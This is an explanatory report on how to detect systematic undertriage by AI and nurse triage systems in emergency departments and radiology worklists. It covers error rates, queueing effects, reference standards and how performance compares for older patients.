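# Detecting systematic undertriage by AI systems that prioritise patients

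## What is undertriage, and how does software set the order of patients?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because more people arrive than doctors can see at once. A nurse usually makes the decision soon after the patient arrives, based on the complaint, the patient's appearance and vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. Undertriage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, and overtriage means giving them a higher one. Software now ranks some patients, or advises the nurse who does, and it can make both errors.

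### The five-level scales

Early triage scales had three levels, usually emergent, urgent and non-urgent. Most departments have since moved to five, which studies have found more reliable, according to the ethical analysis *Emergency department triage*. In the United States 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) has the nurse work through four decision points in a fixed order:

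- A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs? If so, the level is 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation? A patient who may soon deteriorate, who is newly confused, or who is in severe pain or distress gets level 2.
- C. How many types of resource will the patient need before staff can admit or discharge them? None means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, a blood test plus an X-ray as two, and tablets or crutches as none.
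- D. Are the vital signs outside their limits? For an adult these are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders whether the patient belongs at a higher level.

Levels 1 and 2 are therefore based on danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 are based mostly on expected workload. If the nurse does not recognise the danger at point B, only abnormal vital signs at point D can still move the patient to a more urgent level, and some seriously ill people have normal vital signs.

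The ESI sets no waiting times, but the Manchester scale requires a doctor to see the patient immediately or within 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes, depending on the level (*Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients*). The Australasian scale's limits are 0, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. *Drinking from the Holy Grail*, a review of triage systems, notes that the Australasian scale measures urgency and not necessarily severity: a patient with advanced cancer may be gravely ill and still able to wait an hour. Placing a patient in the third level instead of the second adds up to 50 minutes to the permitted wait on the Manchester scale. Under the ESI, the added wait depends on how busy the department is. Crowding had led nurses to choose levels by the number of free beds, so the Emergency Nurses Association removed wording from point B in the current edition to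 keep the level tied to the patient's condition.

### Counting the errors

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is whatever is accepted as the truth about how urgent each patient was. The following example assumes that the standard is correct and uses 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom are urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked urgent | 80 (correct) | 90 (overtriage) | 170 |
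| Ranked low | 20 (undertriage) | 810 (correct) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients who were ranked as urgent, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients who were ranked low, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Some reports calculate "the undertriage rate" as a share of urgent patients, which gives 20% here, and others as a share of all patients, which gives 2%.

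*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California, all under the previous version of the ESI. By the study's definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. But sensitivity was only 65.9% for patients who went on to need a critical intervention, such as a ventilator, which means about a third of them had been assigned level 3 or a less urgent level. Specificity was 83.4%.

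Most prioritisation systems (software that ranks patients, assigns them a triage level or advises on either) first produce a risk score, for example a 12% chance of needing intensive care. The threshold is the score above which a patient is treated as urgent. Lowering it moves more non-urgent patients up the queue but also catches more urgent ones, so a system's sensitivity depends on its threshold.

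Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and got an AUROC of 0.874. They cautioned that such a figure does not establish that software beats ordinary triage at the threshold a hospital would use.

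Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the predicted events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though patients who had been just above the threshold drop below it. Ashour and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed reported calibration incompletely.

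### Four kinds of prioritisation system

A risk model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as intensive care or admission, using vital signs, past visits, the complaint and sometimes the text of the triage note. The software turns that estimate into a suggested triage level, which the nurse accepts or overrides. Some nurses already work with such advice, and *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which they identified critical-care patients more accurately with it. It is unclear how many departments have such a model. In October 2026, Ashour and colleagues still wanted prospective trials at several hospitals before routine use.

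Large language models, the software behind chatbots, take the triage note itself as input and return a triage level or a choice of which of two patients should go first. The answer may be text with no risk score, which leaves the hospital no threshold to adjust. This use is newer, and emergency departments were only starting to test chatbots for triage in October 2026, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). That is a popular-science article, so it is weak evidence of how far the practice has spread.

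Symptom checkers question patients directly and advise them to stay at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care, often with no clinician involved. People also ask general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health for this advice. In England, patients sent general practices 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, though by no means all of these involve AI. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) reported those figures in *AI Triage in Primary Care* and judged most deployments of AI triage in primary care to be early, small or confined to particular conditions. None of the 22 published studies they tabulated had tested AI triage on real patients' data in general practice. Health services are expanding its use anyway. In a short news brief, *What Healthcare Professionals Need to Know*, Pkhakadze (2026) listed validation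 and bias testing among the open questions about the National Health Service's rollout. In the United States, the Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage telephone line to all eight of its sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). The pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, but that figure measures workload and does not show whether any of the diverted callers needed urgent care.

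Software that reorders lists of scans has the longest regulatory record. Radiologists ordinarily read scans in order of arrival. With this software, they read every flagged scan before any unflagged one, as *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) explains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such device in 2018, for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has since cleared more than 87. Clearance permits a device to be sold but does not show how many hospitals have installed it. Hospitals use these devices for head scans, chest X-rays and lung clots, among others. In one live deployment, the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes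 to 19, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*.

### What a low rank does to waiting

Queueing theory can be used to calculate how much longer patients wait when they are ranked low. Suppose patients arrive at random to see one clinician, who finishes with each patient before calling the next, and ranks do not change during the wait. Let W0 be the mean time until the clinician is free of the patient now in the room. Let r be the total load, the share of the clinician's time that all patients together take up, and r1 the load from patients ranked urgent. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived the waits as follows.

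With no triage, a new arrival waits for the work in progress and then for everyone already in the queue. If the average wait is W, the people in the queue represent r × W minutes of work. So W = W0 + rW, which gives

W = W0/(1 − r).

A patient ranked urgent has only other urgent patients ahead, so r1 takes the place of r:

W(high) = W0/(1 − r1).

A patient ranked low waits for everyone already there, and also for every urgent patient who arrives in the meantime and goes ahead. The result is

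W(low) = W0/((1 − r1)(1 − r)).

With W0 = 10 minutes, r = 0.9 and r1 = 0.3, a patient waits 100 minutes under first come, first served, 14 minutes with a high rank, and 143 minutes with a low rank. An urgent patient whom the system ranks low therefore waits ten times as long as with the correct rank, and 43 minutes longer than with no triage.

If all patients take equally long to treat, the average wait across all of them is still 100 minutes, because prioritising only moves waiting from some patients to others. Overtriage therefore lengthens the wait of urgent patients whom the system has missed and ranked low. If false alarms double the urgent load to 0.6, the low-ranked wait rises to 250 minutes. Crowding also lengthens their wait. With r at 0.95 and the other two figures unchanged, the low-ranked wait doubles to 286 minutes while the high-ranked wait stays at 14. As the load approaches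 the clinician's full capacity, the wait of the lowest class grows without limit and the waits of the other classes level off, a result that *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) derives from an earlier formula by Cobham.

The formulas also show when a group's urgent patients would wait longer on average than in a plain queue. At a miss rate of 20%, urgent patients wait 40 minutes on average, compared with 100 in a plain queue. A group's urgent patients gain on average as long as the system's sensitivity for them exceeds r1/r, the share of the work ranked urgent. In this example, they would do worse only if the system missed more than two in three of them. Below that rate, the individuals whom the system misses are still harmed, but this does not show up in the group's average wait. Real departments have several clinicians, and nurses who reassess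 people in the waiting room, so the minutes should not be taken literally.

A patient can also lose their place in the queue when all of the software's output is correct. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA modelled a radiologist's list containing three kinds of stroke, with software that looked for two of them. In the model, patients with the third kind, a bleed over the surface of the brain, waited considerably longer than without the software, although the researchers had ranked that bleed as more urgent than one of the two targeted kinds. The model treats a condition that no device looks for as if a device looked for it with a sensitivity of zero.

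### A simulated list of chest X-rays

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect by simulating about a million X-rays over 11,000 days. The simulation used the timings of 1,408 examinations at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf and the frequency of eight findings in a sample of 600 X-rays. An image classifier placed each X-ray in the list by the most urgent finding it detected. Pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, came first, followed by congestion, a build-up of fluid.

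They ran the list at two thresholds. At the first, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax and missed 18% of those with one. At the second, it missed only 5% but wrongly flagged 20%. A further run used the first threshold and added a cap on waiting time, so that any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front of the list. The table gives the minutes from X-ray to finished report.

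| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Congestion, longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 916 |
| Classifier, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 2,018 |
| Classifier, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 1,877 |
| Few false alarms, with cap | 38.5 | 979 | 1,357 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 510 |

The average wait for a pneumothorax report more than halved, but the longest wait rose by almost five hours because X-rays with a missed finding went to the end of the list. Reducing the misses to 5% did not shorten the longest wait, probably because among so many X-rays even a rare miss can determine the maximum, and the missed X-ray now waited behind more false alarms.

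The cap shortened the longest waits and barely lengthened the average, and Baltruschat and colleagues concluded that it solves the problem. Their figures support this only for pneumothorax, where the longest wait fell to within 10% of what it was when X-rays were read in order of arrival. For the other seven findings, it stayed 40 to 50% above that level. A hospital can't keep lowering the cap, because at some point every X-ray gets top priority and the ranking disappears. The researchers also expected their classifier, whose final training images came mostly from outpatients, to do worse on the hospital's inpatients.

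In the Hamburg sample, 3.8% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so missing 18% of those cases means missing about 7 in every 1,000 X-rays. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a 2026 study of such lists in live use, reported 145,063 chest X-rays in 12 months at its hospital. As a very rough estimate, if the Hamburg rates held there, which they may well not, the classifier would miss a pneumothorax on about 1,000 X-rays a year, though some of those X-rays would still move up the list for another finding.

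### Why staff do not notice

Staff discover overtriage in the course of their normal work. A patient who is ranked too high sees a doctor within minutes, and the doctor finds that nothing much is wrong. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan and sees a healthy lung knows at once that the flag was false. Undertriage is harder to notice, because an urgent patient with a low rank waits unexamined and looks like everyone else in the queue. In the invented department of 1,000 patients, staff would have to reassess about 40 low-ranked people to find one who was urgent.

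Later events seldom expose the error either. If the patient gets worse, staff treat the deterioration, and the record shows a sudden decline without linking it to the patient's rank. If the patient recovers despite the delay, the record shows no sign of the error. Other patients leave before a clinician sees them. Sax and colleagues excluded these visits, which is common because there is no treatment to judge by, so any urgent patients among them are missing from both the 3.3% and the 65.9%. A hospital that reviews only the cases its software moved up can count the false alarms exactly but can't estimate its miss rate.

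## Against what can a triage decision be judged right or wrong?

To calculate a miss rate, researchers must first decide how urgent the low-ranked patients really were. No instrument measures urgency, and a Danish study, *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, notes that there is no established consensus on what true urgency is. Researchers therefore use substitutes. The systematic review *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* counted 47 studies that used hospital admission as a reference standard, 14 that used the resources each patient needed, 13 that used intensive care, 12 that used death in the emergency department and 9 that used expert opinion. Most studies used more than one standard.

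The definition of undertriage can change the measured rate several-fold. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests that the lowest rate may partly reflect a stricter definition tied to harm.

A triage decision can be judged by whether it was reasonable given the information available to the nurse or the software, or by whether it matched what the patient turned out to need. Suppose a woman arrives with mild stomach pain and normal vital signs, and her heart stops an hour later. Experts who read only the triage note may well approve of assigning her level 3, but any standard based on outcomes would count it as an error. Both judgments are defensible, but finding a group that triage misses requires outcome data, because the group's symptoms may look harmless to the experts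 too.

### Agreement with nurses and experts

The nurse's recorded triage level is the easiest standard to obtain, because nearly every visit has one. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, used it to compare two chat tools on the records of 10,030 patients. One tool rated 13.1% of the patients as less urgent than the nurse had, and the other 29.8%. Heerschap and colleagues warned that a disagreement is not necessarily the tool's mistake, because the nurses, unlike the tools, had seen the patients and knew their vital signs.

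A bigger problem is that nurses also make mistakes. Sax and colleagues found that nurses in northern California put about a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or lower. Software that copied those nurses exactly would have a miss rate of 0% against the nurses' levels and about 34% against Sax and colleagues' standard. If it moved one of the missed patients up, the comparison with nurses would count that as overtriage. Measuring agreement with nurses therefore hides any group that nurses already miss. Measuring agreement with an existing algorithm has the same defect. A score based only on vital signs gives a low rank to a patient having a heart attack with normal vital signs, and so will any software that matches the score.

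Expert panels are more careful, because several people consider each case without time pressure. But they still depend on what the nurse wrote down, and they learned from the same textbooks. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* found that every study it retrieved treated clinicians' judgement as the correct answer. The review lists several objections: clinicians often disagree with one another, the studies' methods vary, and defining correctness this way favours clinicians when they are compared with software. Written test cases also tend to leave out patients whose outcome nobody could have predicted.

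At the end of each visit to a Brazilian hospital, the treating doctor entered a second ESI level, knowing which tests and treatments the patient had needed and how the visit had ended. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the nurses' and doctors' levels for 96,071 visits, after grouping the five levels into high, moderate and low. The nurse and the doctor differed in 17% of visits. Of the patients whom nurses had put at level 4 or 5, the doctors placed 18.4% in a more urgent group. Those patients had more admissions and critical outcomes than the other patients nurses had put at those levels, which supports the doctors' view. But judging in hindsight treats events that nobody could have foreseen as errors, and the doctor who ordered the tests also judged how many the patient had needed.

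### What happened to the patient afterwards

Outcomes in the medical record are independent of a panel's opinion of the triage note, but later decisions by doctors and patients affect them.

Counting the resources a patient used suits levels 3 to 5 of the ESI, but it's a poor guide to how much danger the patient was in. Studies cited by Sax and colleagues show that emergency doctors can differ twofold in the resources they use. If doctors take a group's symptoms less seriously, they will order fewer tests for those patients. The patients will then look less urgent than they were, and their undertriage won't show up in the figures.

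Hospital admission measures the need for a bed, which only partly overlaps with the need for fast treatment. A frail person who can't go home alone may be admitted without being urgent, so a correct low rank looks like undertriage. The opposite error can occur with a severe allergic reaction, which needs adrenaline within minutes. The patient may go home the same day, making a dangerously low rank look correct. Admission also depends on local practice. The hospitals in Sax and colleagues' study admitted about 12% of emergency patients, compared with about 40% in seven Dutch departments, calculated from the counts in *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025).

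Intensive care is a stricter criterion, which only 1.3% of patients in the Californian hospitals met. Heerschap and colleagues considered using admission, intensive care and death as their main standard but rejected all three. A patient with life-threatening symptoms may deserve a high priority and still avoid intensive care because staff treated the illness in time. Other patients, many of them old, are too frail for intensive care or have refused it. In either case, a very sick patient looks less urgent in the record.

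Whether a patient received a life-saving intervention within a set time, such as help with breathing in the first hour, is the measure closest to the question at point A of the ESI. It leaves out much of what puts a patient at level 2, including new confusion and severe pain. Researchers also have to decide which interventions count. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* counted direct transfer to the operating theatre as a sign of high urgency. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the undertriage figure for orthopaedic patients, since a broken ankle can need prompt surgery without threatening life.

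### Deaths in the least urgent category

Death is easy to verify, but many things besides triage affect it. Van Wegen and colleagues compared the ESI, the Manchester scale and the Netherlands Triage Standard across 696,518 Dutch visits, merging each scale into four levels. For the least urgent level, they reported in-hospital mortality of 0.8% under the ESI, 6.3% under the Manchester scale and 12.4% under the Netherlands Triage Standard. They concluded that the ESI carried less risk of undertriage.

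The 12.4% is the share of all hospital deaths among patients ranked on the Dutch scale that occurred at its least urgent level (407 of 3,287). It is not the in-hospital death rate at that level, which was 0.65% (407 of 63,039 patients). The corresponding death rates were 0.37% for the Manchester scale and 0.12% for the ESI. The abstract's admission figures for the least urgent level (3.9%, 23.1% and 34.3%) have a similar fault, because they equal the sum of separate percentages for different kinds of ward, each with its own denominator. Per patient, the admission rates were 6.8% for the ESI, 18.9% for Manchester and 26.3% for the Dutch scale.

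Death rates still differ more than fivefold, and undertriage is only one possible reason. The Dutch scale put 39% of patients in its least urgent level, compared with 13% for the ESI. The ESI's resource count leaves few seriously ill people below level 3. The ESI's least urgent patients were also younger, with a median age of 36 against 50. Some of the deaths may have been expected. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*, a 2026 study, suggests this for low-urgency ambulance patients, some of whom may have been travelling to or from palliative care. All the ESI data came from one hospital, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the scale from that of the hospital.

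In a published letter, *Comment on van wegen et al*, Mirhaghi (2025) repeated the 12.4% without questioning it. More usefully, Mirhaghi also compared the share of seriously ill patients whom each scale had placed in its two lower levels. The table gives this miss rate for four outcomes, calculated from van Wegen and colleagues' counts.

| Outcome | ESI | Manchester scale | Dutch scale |
|---|---|---|---|
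| Death in the emergency department | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Intensive care | 17% | 16% | 22% |
| Death later in the hospital stay | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| Admission to an ordinary ward | 68% | 71% | 66% |

By this measure, the ESI has the lowest miss rate only for deaths later in the stay, and only by a small margin. (Mirhaghi gives the ESI 42% for that outcome, but the counts yield 38%.) The Dutch scale has the lowest miss rate for deaths in the department, partly because it placed more patients in its two most urgent levels (26%, against 18% under the ESI). *Manchester Triage System*, a 2026 review, describes a similar reversal in a study of 27,238 patients. An early warning score based on vital signs was better than the Manchester scale at predicting death within 30 days, but worse at predicting admission and intensive care.

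### The Kaiser Permanente study

Sax and colleagues combined several outcomes into a single standard and applied it to all 5,315,176 visits in their study. Patients made these visits between 2016 and 2020 to hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses agreed, over repeated rounds of discussion, which events in a record showed that a patient had been critically ill. An immediate critical event was one within an hour of arrival, such as mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care or death in the department. Other critical events included the same ones after the first hour and some other drugs and treatments. A computer then compared each record with the triage level the nurse had assigned.

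| Nurse's ESI level | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two types of resource and no critical event |
| 2 | an immediate critical event | fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | any critical event | fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | two or more types of resource, admission, or any listed intervention | no resources |
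| 5 | any resource, admission, or any listed intervention | (not possible) |

The team refined these rules on more than 400 records. Pairs of its members then reviewed 200 random records without knowing the computer's verdict, and agreed with it in 96% of them. The reviewers had written the rules themselves, which weakens this support. The check is also weak evidence about undertriage in particular, because only about seven of 200 random visits would be undertriaged at the rate the study found, and the reviewers disagreed with the computer on eight. These disagreements usually involved something that records capture badly, such as pain or psychosocial problems.

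These rules produced the 3.3% undertriage (176,131 visits) and 28.9% overtriage mentioned earlier. Sax and colleagues called about a third of the undertriage "meaningful", mainly patients at level 3 or 4 who had a critical event. Much of the rest was milder, such as a level 4 patient who needed two types of test. With levels 1 and 2 both counted as urgent, sensitivity was 65.9%. Of all patients with an immediate critical event, nurses put 60.9% below level 1 but only 14.1% below level 2. A report could thus truthfully give these nurses an undertriage rate of 3%, 14%, 34% or 61%, depending on the definition.

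Random error hardly matters with five million visits, but faults in the standard do. Concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar, accounted for almost half of the level 3 patients whom the rules counted as undertriaged because of a drug in the second tier of seriousness. Some of those patients may have had normal blood sugar at triage and become ill while they waited, and Sax and colleagues accept that their rules cannot fully allow for unexpected deterioration. The data also exclude patients who left without being seen. Since a long wait can make people leave, an urgent patient given a low rank is more likely to be missing from the data.

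*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) took a step towards measuring harm to patients by starting from the final diagnosis. It examined 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Among patients with a torn aorta, undertriage was associated with delays of 8.9 minutes in ordering a scan and 33.3 minutes in ordering drugs. For heart attacks, it found no significant delay in ordering heart tests, probably because staff do an electrocardiogram quickly regardless of triage rank. A final diagnosis is a good standard for a specific disease, but the sample leaves out patients whose disease was never diagnosed.

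### The choice of denominator

Sax and colleagues' subgroup counts show how much a rate depends on which patients it is calculated over. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. The last column gives the study's published relative risks, adjusted for hospital, vital signs, other illnesses and similar factors.

| Group | Undertriage, all visits | Overtriage, all visits | Undertriage, leaving out overtriaged visits | Adjusted relative risk of undertriage |
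|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% | 5.3% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| Age 18 to 29 | 3.3% | 41.1% | 5.6% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Age 80 and over | 3.0% | 16.6% | 3.6% | 0.66 |
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | 4.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 6.1% | 1.18 |

Per visit, the oldest patients were undertriaged almost as often as young adults, yet their adjusted risk was a third lower. The main reason is that the adjusted analysis compared undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones, which excluded 41% of young adults' visits but only 17% of the oldest patients' visits. Among the remaining visits, 3.6% of the oldest patients' and 5.6% of young adults' were undertriaged, a ratio of 0.65 before any adjustment. Adjustment did change the result for Black patients, reducing their excess risk relative to white patients from 45% to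 18%.

None of these columns is a miss rate, because all of them include people who were never urgent. The two rates are linked by

undertriage per visit = share of visits that are urgent × miss rate.

If two groups each had 1,000 visits and 30 undertriaged patients, both would have an undertriage rate of 3% per visit. But if 200 visits were urgent in one group and only 60 in the other, their miss rates would be 15% and 50%. Groups with the same miss rate can also have different rates per visit. Women's lower rate per visit in the Kaiser data would arise with identical miss rates if urgent illness were a fifth less common in women's visits than in men's. The study's subgroup table doesn't give the number of critically ill patients in each group, so it can't show whether this explains the difference.

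*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of 74,564 behavioural health visits, found undertriage in 8.5% of white children's visits, 8.3% of Black children's and 8.1% of Hispanic children's. These figures imply that urgent visits were missed at similar rates only if the three groups had about the same proportion of urgent visits.

Another option is to divide by the number of patients who got a low rank, which shows how dangerous the slow queue is. Hinson and colleagues did this and found that patients aged 70 and over were more likely to be undertriaged than young adults, the reverse of the Kaiser result. Both results can be true, because older patients may be the most likely to be seriously ill among people at level 4 even if nurses correctly send most seriously ill older patients to level 2.

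The other adjusted risks in the Kaiser study suggest groups that an audit could check. Undertriage was 37% more likely in patients who had recently been in intensive care, 30% more likely in users of insulin or similar diabetes drugs, 22% more likely in those with many other illnesses and 9% more likely in those who came by ambulance. Hispanic and Asian patients had almost the same adjusted risk as white patients.

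### One system, two standards

Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, judged one system against both expert judgement and outcomes. The system gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, each triage note along with relevant passages from Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases. Wong tested it on 236 patients who came to one hospital in 2023, and grouped the five triage categories into immediate, urgent and nonurgent. Urgent patients at that hospital typically waited 32 minutes, and nonurgent patients 240 minutes.

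For the expert standard, two senior nurses ranked every patient from the information available at triage, without seeing the original category, and a third settled their disagreements. The outcome standard, adapted from one used in *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017), covered 226 patients. Thirteen had a life-threatening course, 117 others needed admission or substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs, and 96 needed neither. A nonurgent rank for any of the 130 sicker patients counted as a miss.

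Judged against the experts' rankings, the system undertriaged 3 patients, which is 1.3% of all 236 or 2.3% of the 128 whom the experts had ranked immediate or urgent. It missed 6 of 130 patients (4.6%) when judged against outcomes, while the nurses on duty had missed 13 (10%).

The study's figures imply that no patient was undertriaged by both the experts' rankings and the patients' outcomes. The three patients whom the experts thought undertriaged were ranked immediate by the experts and urgent by the system. None of them had a life-threatening course, since the system ranked all 13 patients who did as immediate. The six patients who were undertriaged judging by their outcomes had been ranked nonurgent by both the system and the experts, so a hospital that relied on the expert panel would have found none of the six.

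Outcomes are not necessarily a better standard than the experts' judgment. The six patients needed a bed or a drip, but not necessarily within half an hour. The sample is also small, so even with no misses among 13 life-threatening cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%. The remaining ten patients left before a doctor saw them, so they have no outcome to judge by. The counts imply that the system had ranked eight of those ten nonurgent. An advantage of using a panel is that the experts could still rank these patients.

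A hospital can check whether a group of patients is being systematically undertriaged by using outcomes to find possible cases, then asking blinded experts whether any information available at triage indicated the danger. The table shows what each standard is useful for.

| Standard | What it measures | Whom it misjudges | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's level or existing algorithm | Agreement with current practice | Hides patients whom nurses or the algorithm already miss | Predicting how software would change the queue; picking out disagreements for review |
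| Expert panel, triage information only | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time | Hides serious illness that looks harmless on paper | Judging avoidable errors; patients who left unseen |
| Treating doctor, in hindsight | What the patient turned out to need, in the doctor's view | Counts unforeseeable events as undertriage | Routine monitoring where doctors already record a level |
| Resources used | Workload | Hides undertriage in groups that get fewer tests; exaggerates it where doctors test heavily | ESI levels 3 to 5 |
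| Hospital admission | Need for a bed | Hides emergencies that staff treat quickly and send home; exaggerates undertriage in frail patients who are stable | Comparisons within one hospital |
| Intensive care | Severe illness that staff treat intensively | Hides patients who recovered through early treatment, or who were too frail for intensive care or refused it | Severe illness, alongside other outcomes |
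| Life-saving intervention within a set time | Immediate danger | Hides severe pain, confusion and treatment that came too late to count; exaggerates undertriage if routine surgery counts | The boundary between levels 1 and 2 and the rest |
| Final diagnosis | Presence of a dangerous disease | Hides patients whom doctors never diagnosed | Diseases in which minutes matter |
| Death | The worst outcome | Hides patients whom staff rescued; exaggerates undertriage where death was expected | Finding cases for individual review |

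## How often has triage by nurses missed older patients and unusual presentations?

A hospital considering a prioritisation system needs to know how often its nurses already miss urgent patients. Estimates of the share of urgent older patients missed range from about one in ten to one in two, mostly because researchers have counted different patients as urgent. The studies that compared older and younger patients mostly don't support the assumption, made in many papers, that triage misses older patients more often. They do show that a low rank is more dangerous for an older person.

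### Patients who needed life-saving treatment at once

Platts-Mills, Travers and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index triage instrument*, reviewed the records of 782 consecutive patients aged 65 or over who came to one academic hospital within a month. Twenty-six of them received an immediate life-saving intervention. Nurses had put 11 of these at level 1, nine at level 2 and six at level 3, so level 1 had a sensitivity of 42.3%. The common statement that the ESI identifies fewer than half of such patients is based on this figure, which counts level 2 as a miss even though patients at level 2 are not supposed to wait either. If only level 3 counts as a miss, the miss rate is 23%. With only 26 patients, the true rate could be between about 9% and 44%.

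Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2012), in *At Risk of Undertriage?*, found a similar sensitivity for level 1, 46.2%, among 519 patients aged 65 or over at the University Hospital in Basel. Two experts re-triaged every patient from the nurse's notes and judged that nurses had undertriaged 117 of them (22.5%). The 22.5% is a share of all 519 patients, so it is not comparable with a miss rate.

A newsletter article, *Undertriaged Elders Might Appear Ignored in Chart* (2013), reported that 13 of the 117 undertriaged patients had received life-saving interventions. The study's own figures imply that 13 is the total for the whole sample. Only seven patients were assigned level 1, and a sensitivity of 46.2% fits only if six of them were among 13 patients who received an intervention. Patients assigned level 1 cannot be undertriaged, so at most seven of the 117 received a life-saving intervention.

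### Comparisons with younger adults

Neither of those studies included younger patients. *Accuracy of Emergency Severity Index in older adults* (Kemp, Alakare and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,370 patients aged 65 or over with 3,141 younger adults at a Finnish hospital in February 2018. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the age groups for any outcome. The study was too small to rule out a difference in accuracy for deaths, because only 20 older and six younger patients died within three days.

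Chung, Namgung and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of the Korean triage and acuity scale in older patients*, studied 37,627 older and 87,220 younger patients at two Korean hospitals. The Korean scale has five levels and is based on the Canadian one. It predicted intensive care less accurately in older patients (AUROC 0.767) than in younger ones (0.842). Later in the visit, staff also moved older patients to a more urgent level more often (1.9% of visits against 1.2%). Chung and colleagues concluded that triage underestimates older patients more than younger ones.

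Their counts do not support that conclusion for intensive care. Among patients who went to intensive care, nurses had put 49.9% at level 3 or lower in both the older and younger groups. The AUROC was lower in older patients largely because nurses gave level 1 or 2 to more of those who did not need intensive care (9%, against 4% of younger patients). The later upgrades are also weak evidence, because intensive care was 3.5 times as common among older patients, so more upgrades per visit would be expected even if nurses missed the same share in both groups. For deaths in hospital, the miss rate was slightly higher in older patients (57% against 52%), but chance could explain the gap.

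*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It defined a critical outcome as death in the hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC was again lower in older patients, at 0.754 for people aged 80 and over and 0.818 for those aged 18 to 64. Yet among patients who had a critical outcome, nurses had put a smaller share of those aged 80 and over at level 3 or lower (11.1% against 14.0%). Adjusting for vital signs and complaint did not change the direction of this difference. The Kaiser study likewise found a lower adjusted risk of undertriage in its oldest patients.

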